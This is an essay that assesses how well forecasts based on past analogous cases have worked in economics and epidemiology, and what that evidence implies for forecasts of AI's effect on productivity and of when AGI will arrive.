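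McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same exercise. A group at a private-equity company forecast the return on a current investment by working through its steps and milestones, and their median answer was about 50 percent. They then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones. Their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. The investors were more hopeful than their own records justified, but the exercise doesn't show how accurate either figure was, because it compares expected returns and not the return that the investment eventually made.

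In the second test, Lovallo and colleagues forecast film revenue by combining a reference class with ratings of similarity, and their forecasts were better than those of regression models. Lovallo gives some details in the McKinsey podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers chose 40 comparison films by genre, actors and story line. Ordinary people then rated how similar each one was to the new film, after seeing only a poster and a line or two of description. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual predictors, such as budget, the average error was 25 percent.

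Lovallo contrasts this with a studio head who put his own average error at 100 percent and said he usually worked from one analogy, or at most two. The comparison is loose because the studio head was guessing, and his own examples show a smaller error. In them, a film forecast to make $100 million made $50 million or $150 million, which is an error of half the forecast. The finding that similarity ratings improved on regression is more reliable, since both methods were tested on the same films.

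### Large pools of companies

Companies report results every year, so researchers can test matched forecasts on them many thousands of times. Easton, Kapons and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, forecast a company's earnings in three steps:

1. Take the company's earnings over the past two years, relative to its market value.
2. Find the 90 cases from earlier years with the most similar two-year records.
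3. Use the median of what those companies earned next, scaled to the target's size.

The study used data from 1979 to 1995 to choose the two years and the 90 cases, then tested the method on data from 1998 to 2018. This guards against choosing settings that look good only by luck. The forecasts for one, two and three years ahead were all more accurate than assuming unchanged earnings, using several popular regression models, or taking the median of 90 companies picked at random.

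Only about 16 percent of the matched companies were in the target's own industry, under a 12-industry classification. Matching on longer histories or on more traits made the forecasts worse, because each extra trait loosened the match on recent earnings. Easton and colleagues also found that when the 90 matched companies went on to have very different earnings, the forecast for the target was usually less accurate, so a wide spread can serve as a warning.

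In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) used data on 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019 to forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single figure. For each company, they collected a reference class of earlier cases that were similar on one trait and used the spread of their later growth as the forecast. If such forecasts are right, 10 percent of companies should grow more slowly than the 10th percentile of their reference class, half should grow more slowly than its median, and so on.

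The best trait for grouping companies was the past change in operating margin, the share of sales left as profit after running costs. For growth one year ahead, the actual percentages differed from the correct ones by only 0.17 percentage points on average. Grouping companies by industry, the usual practice, did worst at one, three and five years.

This test has two weaknesses. Theising and colleagues tried 324 combinations of trait, class size and length of record for each horizon and reported the best, so some of the success is probably luck. A forecaster could also get the percentages about right without good matches, by giving every company the same range, taken from all companies, if growth rates were stable over time. But the forecaster would learn nothing about any particular company.

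The data also left out companies that disappeared before the end of the forecast period. Over one year, 97 percent of companies survived, but over ten years only 48 percent did. The ten-year forecasts therefore apply only to companies that survive the full ten years, and nobody knows in advance which ones will.

### New products

New products are a harder case because they have no sales history to match on. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) tested forecasts for 21 products launched in the United States after 1995, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. The past cases were 23 older products, such as colour televisions with stereo sound, fax machines and video recorders.

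They used the Bass model, a standard description of how a product spreads. If m is the total number of eventual buyers and Y is the number so far, then

new buyers in year t = (p + q × Y_(t−1)/m) × (m − Y_(t−1))

The last bracket is the number of people who haven't bought yet. The coefficient p is the rate at which they buy on their own initiative, and q measures how strongly they imitate earlier buyers. A forecaster can estimate p and q from older products and apply them to a new one.

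Goodwin and colleagues measured each forecast's average error as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales. The first two rows of the table show how low the error could be with perfect hindsight.

| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own later sales | 13.7% |
| The single older product that turned out to fit best | 30.1% |
| One older product picked at random | 69.3% |
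| The most similar older product | 64.9% |
| The three most similar | 59.4% |
| The five most similar | 53.4% |
| All 23 older products | 53.3% |
| Regression on product traits | 53.8% |
| Published averages, first set | 103.1% |
| Published averages, second set | 69.0% |

Choosing the most similar product was not significantly better than picking one at random. Averaging helped much more than matching did. When Goodwin and colleagues averaged randomly chosen products, most of the gain came from the first five or six.

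The similarity measure may partly explain this result. It combined 13 traits, such as portability and the number of days an average earner would have to work to buy the product, without giving extra weight to those that mattered. Some of the traits did predict p and q in the regression, so the irrelevant ones may have obscured their effect. Forecasts for one unusual product, the personal video recorder, also had errors above 200 percent with some methods. With that product excluded, forecasts based on the five most similar products had an average error of 46.8 percent, slightly better than the 50.5 percent for forecasts based on all 23.

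A larger problem was that imitation had become stronger among the newer products, perhaps because news travelled faster online or prices fell faster. The regression underestimated q by 0.26 on average. With p at 0.02, raising q from 0.4 to 0.66 moves peak sales from about seven years after launch to about five. Every past case came from before this change, so no choice of weights could have fully corrected for it.

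A real forecaster would have done worse than the table suggests. Goodwin and colleagues took the market size m from each new product's own later sales, to keep the test focused on p and q. A company would have to estimate m before launch and could get it badly wrong.

### The COVID-19 recession

In early 2020, economists had to forecast a recession unlike any in their data. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, tried to learn from the financial crisis of 2008. They began with models that predict a country's economic growth from monthly indicators, then compared several ways to improve them. One was to estimate the models only on similar past periods. Another was to correct the new forecasts by the errors that the same models had made in the earlier crisis:

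corrected forecast = model forecast + (actual growth in the earlier crisis − model forecast at that time)

If a model predicts a fall of 1 percent, and its forecast was 2 percentage points too optimistic at the same stage of the financial crisis, the corrected forecast is a fall of 3 percent. This correction resembles Lin and Eck's adjustment for a share price after an oil shock, but uses a single past case.

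The correction gave the best results for the United States. It brought the estimate for the first quarter of 2020 closer to the actual figure and made forecasts based on different indicators much more alike. The corrected forecasts also showed a much slower recovery than the uncorrected ones, but US output passed its pre-pandemic level in the first half of 2021, far sooner than after the financial crisis. The earlier crisis was a useful guide to how the models would fail at the start of a sudden recession, but not to the recovery, which depended on a different mechanism, since businesses that had closed because of a virus could reopen quickly.

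### Transferring the shape of an event

Sridhar, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Event Signature Transfer*, developed a method for carrying over the whole path of a past event. They fit a trend and a seasonal pattern to the past case's history before the event, and extend both through the event. The event's signature is the ratio of what happened to what this baseline predicts. They then apply the signature to an ordinary forecast for the target:

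new forecast = ordinary forecast × (actual ÷ expected in the past event)^w

The analyst chooses the strength w. If the past event cut sales to 70 percent of the expected level and the ordinary forecast for the target is 200, the new forecast is 140 when w is 1 and about 167 when w is 0.5. The analyst can also delay the effect or stretch it over a longer period.

Sridhar and colleagues tried this on twelve real episodes. For example, they used the snowmelt in the Yampa River in May 2009 to adjust a forecast for May 2023, and public attention to the 2020 US election to adjust a forecast for 2024. For five episodes, the table gives the percentage reduction in error compared with the ordinary forecast. "Replay" means copying the past path after adjusting only its scale, without removing its trend and seasons.

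| Episode | Replay | Event signature |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline prices and Hurricane Harvey | 80.4 | 88.6 |
| Refinery activity and Hurricane Harvey | −140.3 | 70.2 |
| Unemployment claims in Michigan | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| Air pollution from fireworks in Los Angeles | 65.7 | 61.6 |
| Monsoon in Mumbai | −479.3 | 45.1 |

The method reduced the error in all twelve episodes, by 21.7 to 88.6 percent, and outperformed replay and two other methods in eleven of them. Copying a past path without first removing its background can evidently make a forecast much worse.

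But Sridhar and colleagues chose the past events, and the settings for strength and timing, after seeing the outcomes, so these are not real forecasts. They acknowledge that the results show what the method can express, not that anyone could have found the right settings in advance. This kind of hindsight can improve accuracy a great deal. In the Bass model test, knowing the best analogue beforehand would have cut the error from about 65 percent to 30 percent. The method also takes its range of uncertainty entirely from the ordinary forecast, so if the analyst picks the wrong past event, the forecast moves to the wrong place without showing any more uncertainty.

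### When matching worked

The clearest successes matched cases on earlier values of the outcome itself. Easton and colleagues matched companies on past earnings, and the lottery study had six years of past earnings to use. Goodwin and colleagues had only product descriptions, and their measure of similarity barely helped. Broad labels did badly partly because companies in the same industry can have quite different records. A long list of traits was no substitute for past outcomes, since it made the earnings forecasts worse and had mixed results in the project forecasts mentioned earlier.

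Successful forecasts also drew on many cases. Easton and colleagues averaged 90 close matches from thousands of candidates. With few candidates, even the best match may be poor, and the forecast then depends mostly on averaging rather than on the closeness of the matches.

In most of the failures, the pool and the target differed in an important way that the traits didn't capture. The survey men differed from the trainees, school systems differed between countries, and electronics spread faster after 1995. A theory of the mechanism sometimes helps. Andrews and colleagues found that economic models made better predictions than flexible algorithms for unfamiliar lotteries.

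Failures of this kind are hard to see in advance. A leave-one-out test on Goodwin and colleagues' 23 older products would not have detected the rise in imitation. Sorting the same products by launch date and forecasting the later ones from the earlier ones might have revealed a trend, if the change had already begun. Forecasters with a pool of dated transitions can run the same check, although with a dozen cases they could detect only a strong trend.

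## The record of matched predictions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have tested matched comparisons in much the same two ways as economists. They have compared patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't, then checked the results against a randomised trial. Hormone therapy after the menopause is the best-known case in which the two disagreed. Epidemiologists have also forecast outbreaks from earlier outbreaks.

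### Hormone therapy and heart disease

By the late 1990s, many observational studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled such studies and put the relative risk at 0.66 for oestrogen combined with progestin, meaning users had about a third less heart disease than other women.

*A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) reported on 70,533 nurses followed for up to 20 years. After adjusting only for age, women currently taking hormones had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never taken them. Users were leaner and smoked less. Adjusting for these and other known risk factors raised the figure only to 0.61, and adding diet, exercise, aspirin and vitamins raised it to 0.64.

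The Women's Health Initiative, a trial already under way when the nurses' results came out, randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports a hazard ratio of 1.24, meaning that the hormone group developed heart disease at a 24 percent higher rate. In the first year the ratio was 1.81. The absolute difference over the whole trial was small, at 39 cases per 10,000 women per year with hormones against 33 with placebo, and the confidence interval for the overall ratio ran from 1.00 to 1.54. But the result was clearly incompatible with a reduction of a third or more.

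Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study data on hormone therapy and got much closer to the results of the Women's Health Initiative trial. They treated the data as a sequence of trials, each comparing women who had just started hormones with eligible women who hadn't. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up. Before this reanalysis, a hidden confounder such as general health had been the obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies.

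The original analysis had compared current users with women who had never used hormones, and many of the users had started years earlier. Such a comparison can make a harmful drug look protective. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 women start a therapy, 1,000 similar women don't, and 100 women in each group have vulnerable hearts. Without the therapy, 20 percent of the vulnerable women and 1 percent of the others have a heart attack in any two-year period. The therapy raises the vulnerable women's risk to 60 percent for the first two years and has no effect afterwards.

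| | Starters | Non-starters |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in years 1–2 | 69 | 29 |
| Women with no heart attack so far | 931 | 971 |
| Heart attacks in years 3–4 | 17 | 25 |
| Risk in years 3–4 | 1.8% | 2.6% |

A study that enrols healthy women at the start of year 3 will find about 30 percent less risk among users, although the therapy never protected anyone. The study misses the women whom the therapy harmed early. Matching on weight or smoking won't fix this, because the error comes from when the study starts counting.

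Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, write that the reanalysis found an increased risk similar to the trial's. That is true of the first two years, though the interval ran from 0.92 to 2.20, but the estimate for the whole follow-up, 0.96, is close to no effect. Hernán and colleagues thought the remaining differences from the trial could largely reflect how long the women had been past menopause and how long each study followed them. They already knew the trial's result when they began the reanalysis.

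Someone collecting past transitions can make the same mistake by adding technologies to the pool only once they are in wide use, which introduces survivorship bias.

### Designing a comparison like a trial

Epidemiologists now call this approach target trial emulation. As Hansford and colleagues describe it, the researcher first writes down the randomised trial that would answer the question, including who could join, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start and what it would measure. The researcher then reproduces each part as closely as possible using existing records and adjusts for measured differences between the groups.

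The most important rule is that eligibility, assignment to a treatment and the start of follow-up all happen at the same moment, known as time zero. Breaking this rule can create "immortal time." Suppose a study compares lung cancer patients who have surgery within six months of diagnosis with those who don't, and counts survival from diagnosis. Anyone who dies while waiting for surgery is counted in the no-surgery group, so the surgery group appears to survive longer even if surgery has no effect. In one study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, an analysis with this flaw gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which suggests a large benefit. With the timing corrected, the ratio was 1.12, compatible with the trial's result.

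Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies, more than three-quarters of which had at least one avoidable bias from a badly chosen time zero.

### How often emulations agree with trials

In the largest planned test, a project called RCT-DUPLICATE, Wang and Schneeweiss used American insurance claims to emulate 30 completed drug trials and two that were still running (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). Wang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including most of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs (*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, 2026). The table gives the correlation between the effects in the emulations and in the trials.

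| Comparison | Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all trials | 32 | 0.82 |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close emulations | 16 | 0.93 |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, loose emulations | 16 | 0.53 |
| 2026 review, all pairs | 106 | 0.58 |
| 2026 review, close emulations | 62 | 0.83 |

(Slides from the project team, in Duke University's *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), put the first two figures at 0.80 and 0.94.)

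An emulation counts as close if the records capture the outcome and the comparison treatment well and the trial had none of four hard-to-copy features, such as treatment that began in hospital. In the 2026 review, 87 percent of close emulations had results that differed from their trial's by no more than chance would explain, compared with 68 percent of other emulations.

On average the emulations were nearly unbiased, with estimates 3 percent lower than the trials', but only 59 percent of the individual estimates came within 20 percent of the trial's figure. As with the job-training data, the average was close even though single cases had large errors. Emulations tended to understate effects on blood clots and major heart problems, and to overstate effects on respiratory outcomes.

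Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, takes a harsher view, comparing the loose emulations to flipping a coin because their conclusions about statistical significance matched the trials' only half the time. This is too harsh, because agreement on significance is a poor measure. Two perfect trials of an effective drug, each with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, agree on significance only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. The correlation of 0.53 is better evidence that loose emulations are unreliable.

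Vart's other objection is harder to answer. Doctors decide whom to treat partly on frailty, memory and the patient's own wishes, which databases seldom record. The traits they do record can also be wrong. In one New York hospital's records, 36 percent of smoking data were listed as "unknown", and more than half of patients had implausible changes recorded, such as from current smoker to never having smoked. Good timing doesn't correct these problems, so researchers still need checks for hidden confounders, such as negative controls.

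### Explaining the disagreements

If forecasters could tell in advance which comparisons will fail, a moderate success rate would matter less. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, looked for warning signs in 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. They measured disagreement on a scale where 1 means no more than chance. The pairs scored 1.9, and taking three features of the trials into account brought the score down to almost exactly 1:

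- Treatment began in hospital, which insurance claims don't record.
- Patients had to stop a drug they were already taking, so part of the measured effect came from stopping it.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often quit before it did.

In each of these cases, the trial and the emulation measured the effects of somewhat different treatments, rather than the same treatment in different patients. The same problem arises with past transitions when two countries both "electrified" but one wired its factories and the other wired only its street lamps.

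However, Heyard and colleagues chose the three features from 1,024 combinations of ten, using only 29 pairs. The 2026 review offers a partial check, since most of its pairs came from elsewhere. Delayed effects were again associated with worse agreement, but stopping an earlier drug made no difference. The review's final model explained only about 10 percent of the variation in disagreement. The RCT-DUPLICATE team also defined "close" after the fact, so that label deserves some caution.

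Another reason to expect worse results in a real forecast is that every emulation in the 2026 review came after its trial had been published, so the researchers could have known the answer. The review cites an earlier study of 16 comparisons in which the observational result came first. Those observational studies markedly overstated the benefits of treatment, and their estimates for mortality differed from the trials' by a factor of 1.31. Most such studies weren't designed as emulations, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from poor design and how much from not knowing the trial results.

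### Forecasting influenza from past winters

Outbreak forecasters get no such hint, at least when they forecast in real time. Their task is also closer to forecasting a transition, because the cases they use came before the one they are forecasting.

The method of analogues, which Lorenz had tried on the weather, reached epidemiology in 2003, when Cécile Viboud and colleagues applied it to influenza. *Predicting influenza with dynamical methods* sets out how it works:

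1. Take the number of cases in each of the last few weeks.
2. Search the historical record for stretches of the same length with similar numbers, using straight-line distance.
3. Look up what happened next in each of the closest matches.
4. Average those values to get the forecast.

Suppose the last three weeks brought 40, 60 and 90 cases per 100,000 people.

| Past winter | Three matching weeks | Distance | Following week |
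|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42, 61, 88 | 3.0 | 120 |
| B | 38, 57, 93 | 4.7 | 135 |
| C | 45, 64, 86 | 7.5 | 105 |
| D | 90, 60, 40 | 70.7 | 30 |

The three closest matches give a forecast of (120 + 135 + 105)/3 = 120. Winter D had the same average number of cases, but its epidemic was dying out, so matching on the path rather than the level excludes it. To forecast five weeks ahead, the forecaster averages the values five weeks after each match.

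The method assumes that similar recent histories lead to similar futures, at least for a while. It doesn't need a theory of how influenza spreads or an estimate of how many people are immune.

Viboud and colleagues had 938 weeks of French data, from 1984 to 2002, for the whole country and its 21 regions. They compared the method of analogues with autoregressive models, which forecast each value from a weighted sum of recent ones. For the regions, the correlation between the analogue forecasts and actual incidence fell from 0.81 one week ahead to 0.66 ten weeks ahead. For the autoregressive models it fell from 0.73 to −0.09, so their ten-week forecasts were useless.

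The difference probably comes from turning points. An epidemic grows by multiplication, so small errors in the growth rate compound. If a forecaster overestimates the weekly growth factor by 10 percent, the forecast is 10 percent too high after one week, 46 percent after four and 159 percent after ten. Records of past winters include the peak and decline as well as the rise, so their average turns down at roughly the right time. Some of the accuracy at ten weeks may also come from seasonality, since influenza returns to France every winter.

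The 938 weeks covered only about 18 winters, and neighbouring regions mostly went through the same epidemics, so the pool held fewer separate cases than the number of weeks suggests. *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong* counted only 14 to 16 epidemics of each type of influenza between 1998 and 2013. That study used an even simpler analogue forecast as a naive baseline for more elaborate methods, drawing the time from onset to peak at random from past epidemics.

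### A disease with no past seasons

In early 2020, forecasters had no earlier COVID-19 seasons to search. They could have used influenza seasons, but populations already have some immunity to influenza, and governments don't usually close schools and workplaces to stop it. An influenza season could match the first weeks of COVID-19 perfectly and then peak for reasons that didn't apply to the new virus.

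Forecasters who lack local outbreaks to match can use outbreaks from other places. *Learning from the past*, published in 2023, extends the method of analogues to forecast a country's COVID-19 curve from the curves of many other countries. By then the pandemic had produced many waves to match, but the method would have had few early on, when forecasts were needed most.

The synthetic method of analogues, which Alexander Murph and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the missing history with simulated epidemics. They generated a large library of curves covering a wide range of possible outbreaks, matched the latest real data to short segments of those curves, and forecast from what came next in the closest matches. The method had a lower average absolute error than 78 percent of the models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many research teams. It beat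 76 percent of them on a score that also accounts for the forecast's range of uncertainty.

These are good results for a method that used no history of the disease. But the Hub's teams were forecasting in real time, while Murph and colleagues designed their method after the waves were over. The Hub's standard forecasts also covered only the next one to four weeks. Over such a short period, an epidemic can rise, level off or fall in a limited number of ways, and a large enough library will contain something similar to most of them.

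The library can't show how an epidemic will change when the cause lies outside the data. Suppose two simulated outbreaks both go from 10 to 20 to 40 weekly cases, then one doubles again to 80 while the other levels off at 40 because people stay at home. Both match a real outbreak at 40 cases equally well. Averaging them gives a forecast of 60 cases for the following week, which is wrong either way. Because the outbreaks are simulated, the library contains the modeller's assumptions about how often each outcome happens, but no evidence about which one is coming.

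### Borrowing Wuhan's curve

The most influential early forecast for the United States relied on a real analogue. In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published forecasts of deaths and hospital demand for each state. It fitted cumulative deaths per person to an S-shaped curve,

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

where p is the final death rate, β is the date when daily deaths peak and α sets how fast the epidemic rises and falls. The function erf climbs smoothly from −1 to 1. Most states had seen few deaths, so their own data said little about the peak. IHME therefore drew on Wuhan, where deaths had already peaked, to estimate how long the peak takes to arrive after a place imposes strict social distancing. Later versions added places in Italy and Spain.

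IHME's first forecast was for about 81,000 American deaths over four months, with a range from 38,000 to 162,000, and fewer than ten deaths a day by early June. On April 8 IHME lowered the total to about 60,000 by early August. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April, and hundreds of people a day were still dying in June. By the end of July the toll was about 150,000, which was just inside the original range, but the forecast was plainly wrong about how quickly deaths would fall.

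The intervals for individual states also failed. Roman Marchant and colleagues checked the forecasts of next-day deaths and found that the actual number fell outside the 95 percent interval as much as 70 percent of the time, instead of the expected 5 percent.

Part of the trouble was the formula, which produces a symmetrical curve of daily deaths. If deaths take three weeks to climb from 250 a day to 2,000, the formula predicts that they will take three weeks to fall back to 250. In many states, deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen.

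The choice of past cases made this worse. Only places where deaths had already peaked could supply the timing of a peak, so the pool contained only places that had brought their first wave under control. It left out places where deaths were still climbing or would level off and stay high. This is the same error as averaging only the technologies that have finished spreading. The matching was also too coarse, because the model treated all "strict distancing" alike, even though Wuhan's lockdown was far stricter than anything an American state imposed. The model also assumed that distancing would stay in place. In May IHME added a model of transmission, which could represent people mixing more as restrictions eased.

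McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 people as mpox spread to new countries in 2022. Most of these judgment forecasts also underestimated the outbreak, and the value forecasters thought most likely tended to follow the latest count. The combined forecast still beat three simple statistical models at two to eight weeks, although at one week it lost to a model that assumed no change. The statistical models were deliberately crude, so this is weak evidence for human judgment, but it suggests that judgment can help when a disease has too little history to provide analogues.

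### When people respond to the forecast

The French influenza forecasts drew on many comparable winters, in which the disease spread by much the same mechanism. Most people didn't change their behaviour when influenza arrived. During COVID-19, behaviour and policy changed within weeks, sometimes because of the forecasts. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, cite this feedback as the most important difference between forecasting disease and forecasting weather. If a forecast of a large outbreak leads a government to prevent it, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

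Adding past cases doesn't solve this problem unless they include similar responses. Forecasters can learn what an unchecked epidemic does from outbreaks that governments ignored, but not how soon people will act. Even cases that include responses may be a poor guide if the response depends on what people learned from the last outbreak, because each case then changes the next.

Lauer and colleagues recommend making a separate forecast for each course of action a government might take. Transmission models suit this better than analogues do, because a forecaster can lower the rate of contact between people and recalculate, although the result then depends on strong assumptions about the effect of the government's action. A forecaster using analogues could still group past outbreaks by how governments responded, make a forecast from each group, and use political judgment to choose between them.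 With a dozen outbreaks and four kinds of response, each forecast would rest on an average of three cases.

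## Forecasting transformative AI from past technologies

Forecasters have used past cases to predict how much AI will raise productivity, when it will match human abilities, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. None of these forecasts follows the full procedure of measuring traits, fitting weights and testing them on left-out cases. Most take a number from a few cases chosen by judgment and apply it to AI, so the results depend heavily on which cases were chosen and how they differ from AI.

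### Electricity and computers as past cases

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, compared yearly growth in labour productivity before and during the spread of two earlier technologies.

| Past case | Before | During | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points |
| Information technology in the US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points |

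If AI's effect matches electricity's, productivity growth will be 1.3 percentage points a year higher over the decade from 2024. If it matches information technology's, growth will be 0.8 points higher. Over ten years, output per hour would end up about 14 percent higher in the first case and 8 percent higher in the second. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, as it did with electricity and information technology.

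Giving electricity a weight of w, and information technology the rest, produces

forecast = 1.3w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 + 0.5w

Since w lies between 0 and 1, every choice of weights gives a rise between 0.8 and 1.3 points. That range measures how much the two past cases differ, not how uncertain AI's effect is. Even if AI were exchangeable with them, its effect would fall outside their range two-thirds of the time.

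The choice of cases is also open to question. Aghion and Bunel take their electricity case from Europe and their computer case from the United States. European firms bought computers too, but Europe had no comparable surge in productivity, so including Europe's experience with computers would lower the bottom of the range. Comparing two periods also attributes the effects of everything else that changed between them to the technology. Aghion and Bunel drop the years 1914 to 1920 because of the First World War, but the following decade still included recovery from the war and the start of the Depression.

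They also base the timing on electricity. Its gains came about thirty years after its invention, because factories first had to replace a central drive shaft with a separate motor on each machine. Statistical machine learning gained ground in the 1990s, so the same lag puts AI's gains in the next few years. Counting from the deep learning boom of 2012 would put them in the early 2040s.

The most important unmatched trait is the automation of research. Aghion and Bunel distinguish AI that helps produce goods and services, which raises growth for a while, from AI that helps produce ideas, which could raise it permanently. They leave out the second effect because its size is hard to estimate. Electric motors and office computers helped researchers but couldn't replace them, so no case in the pool matches AI on this trait. AI also differs in that a few large companies already dominate the data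 and computing power it needs, which could reduce its effect on growth. Aghion and Bunel think similar dominance helped end the computer boom.

They also made a second estimate without past cases, by multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those worth automating, the labour cost saved and labour's share of value added:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, in total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both labour and capital. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists a multiplier of about 1.5 for converting such gains to labour productivity, which gives 1.0 point a year, in the middle of the historical range. Both estimates omit the automation of research, so their agreement is only limited reassurance. The formula is also sensitive to its inputs. The economist Daron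 Acemoglu used it to get 0.07 points, and the plausible input values that Aghion and Bunel collected give results from 0.07 to 1.24.

Forecasts that assume AI can automate nearly all work are much higher. Cunningham lists a model by Korinek and Suh in which growth reaches about 18 percent a year if full automation takes 20 years. He also lists one from the research group Epoch AI in which growth reaches 30 percent, although its lead author doesn't personally expect growth that fast within a decade. Whether these figures are realistic depends on which theories of automation are correct, and the two past cases can't test those theories.

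### What the latest productivity figures can test

US output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In December the bureau raised its estimate of that quarter's growth from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026). If the figures for earlier quarters don't change, growth over the year becomes about 2.4 percent.

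To find AI's contribution to growth, a forecaster has to assume a growth rate without AI and subtract it. In the table, that rate comes from two periods in Aghion and Bunel's data.

| Assumed growth without AI | Excess, first estimate | Excess, revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0%, as in 2008–2017 | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 1.4%, as in 1984–1995 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |

Two of the four results fall inside the forecast range, one is above it, and one is below it. A single revision moved both rows across a boundary. Quarterly figures are also erratic. For example, Newsroom America had reported second-quarter growth of only 1.4 percent.

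More years of data will help only slowly. Suppose that yearly productivity growth varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for reasons unrelated to AI. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n, so an effect of 0.8 points would take about 14 years to reach two standard errors. Distinguishing an effect of 0.8 points from one of 1.3 would take about 36 years, much longer than the decade the forecast covers. If AI automates most work in the next few years and growth stays near 2 percent, the data could still rule out the very high forecasts. Until AI automates most work, ordinary growth is compatible with both a small eventual effect and a huge one.

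### A prior for the arrival of AGI

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be developed by asking how long comparable projects have taken. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who, since AI research began in 1956, had learned only how much effort had gone into it and that it hadn't yet produced AGI.

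Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial guess. The smaller it is, the faster failures lower the estimate. With v = 1, the chance of success within the next m years works out as

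m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for a forecaster with no background knowledge, corresponds to N = 2. After 64 years of failure, it gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20 percent, of AGI by 2036. But it implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of success in their first year, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore used four reference classes to choose a more sensible N.

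| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields are trying to build now | About 10 attempts, with less than half a success expected per decade | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
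| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly chance of a solution | About 1/170 |

Davidson preferred 1/300, which gives a 16/379, or 4 percent, chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by researchers' working time raises this to 8 percent, and counting them by growth in computing power raises it to 15 percent, because so much of the total effort is recent. He combined the three versions, gave a 10 percent initial weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

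The pools are weak, as Davidson acknowledges. The first contains only successes, and he lowered one of his estimates to allow for this. The third contains at most two cases. Davidson included cases that fit a broad description rather than matching them to AGI on measured traits, so he had to judge how relevant each pool was. These judgments affect the forecast much more than the mathematics does. With a first-year chance of 1/300, moving the start of AI research from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Changing the first-year chance from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the forecast from 1.5 to 8.9 percent.

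A commenter on the forum post *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that AI research has no clear "first trial", and that the chance of success in such a trial would not help predict success in later ones. Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after a few decades the two models' yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of each other. This answers the objection to the model's structure, but not the objection that nobody knows what number to put into it.

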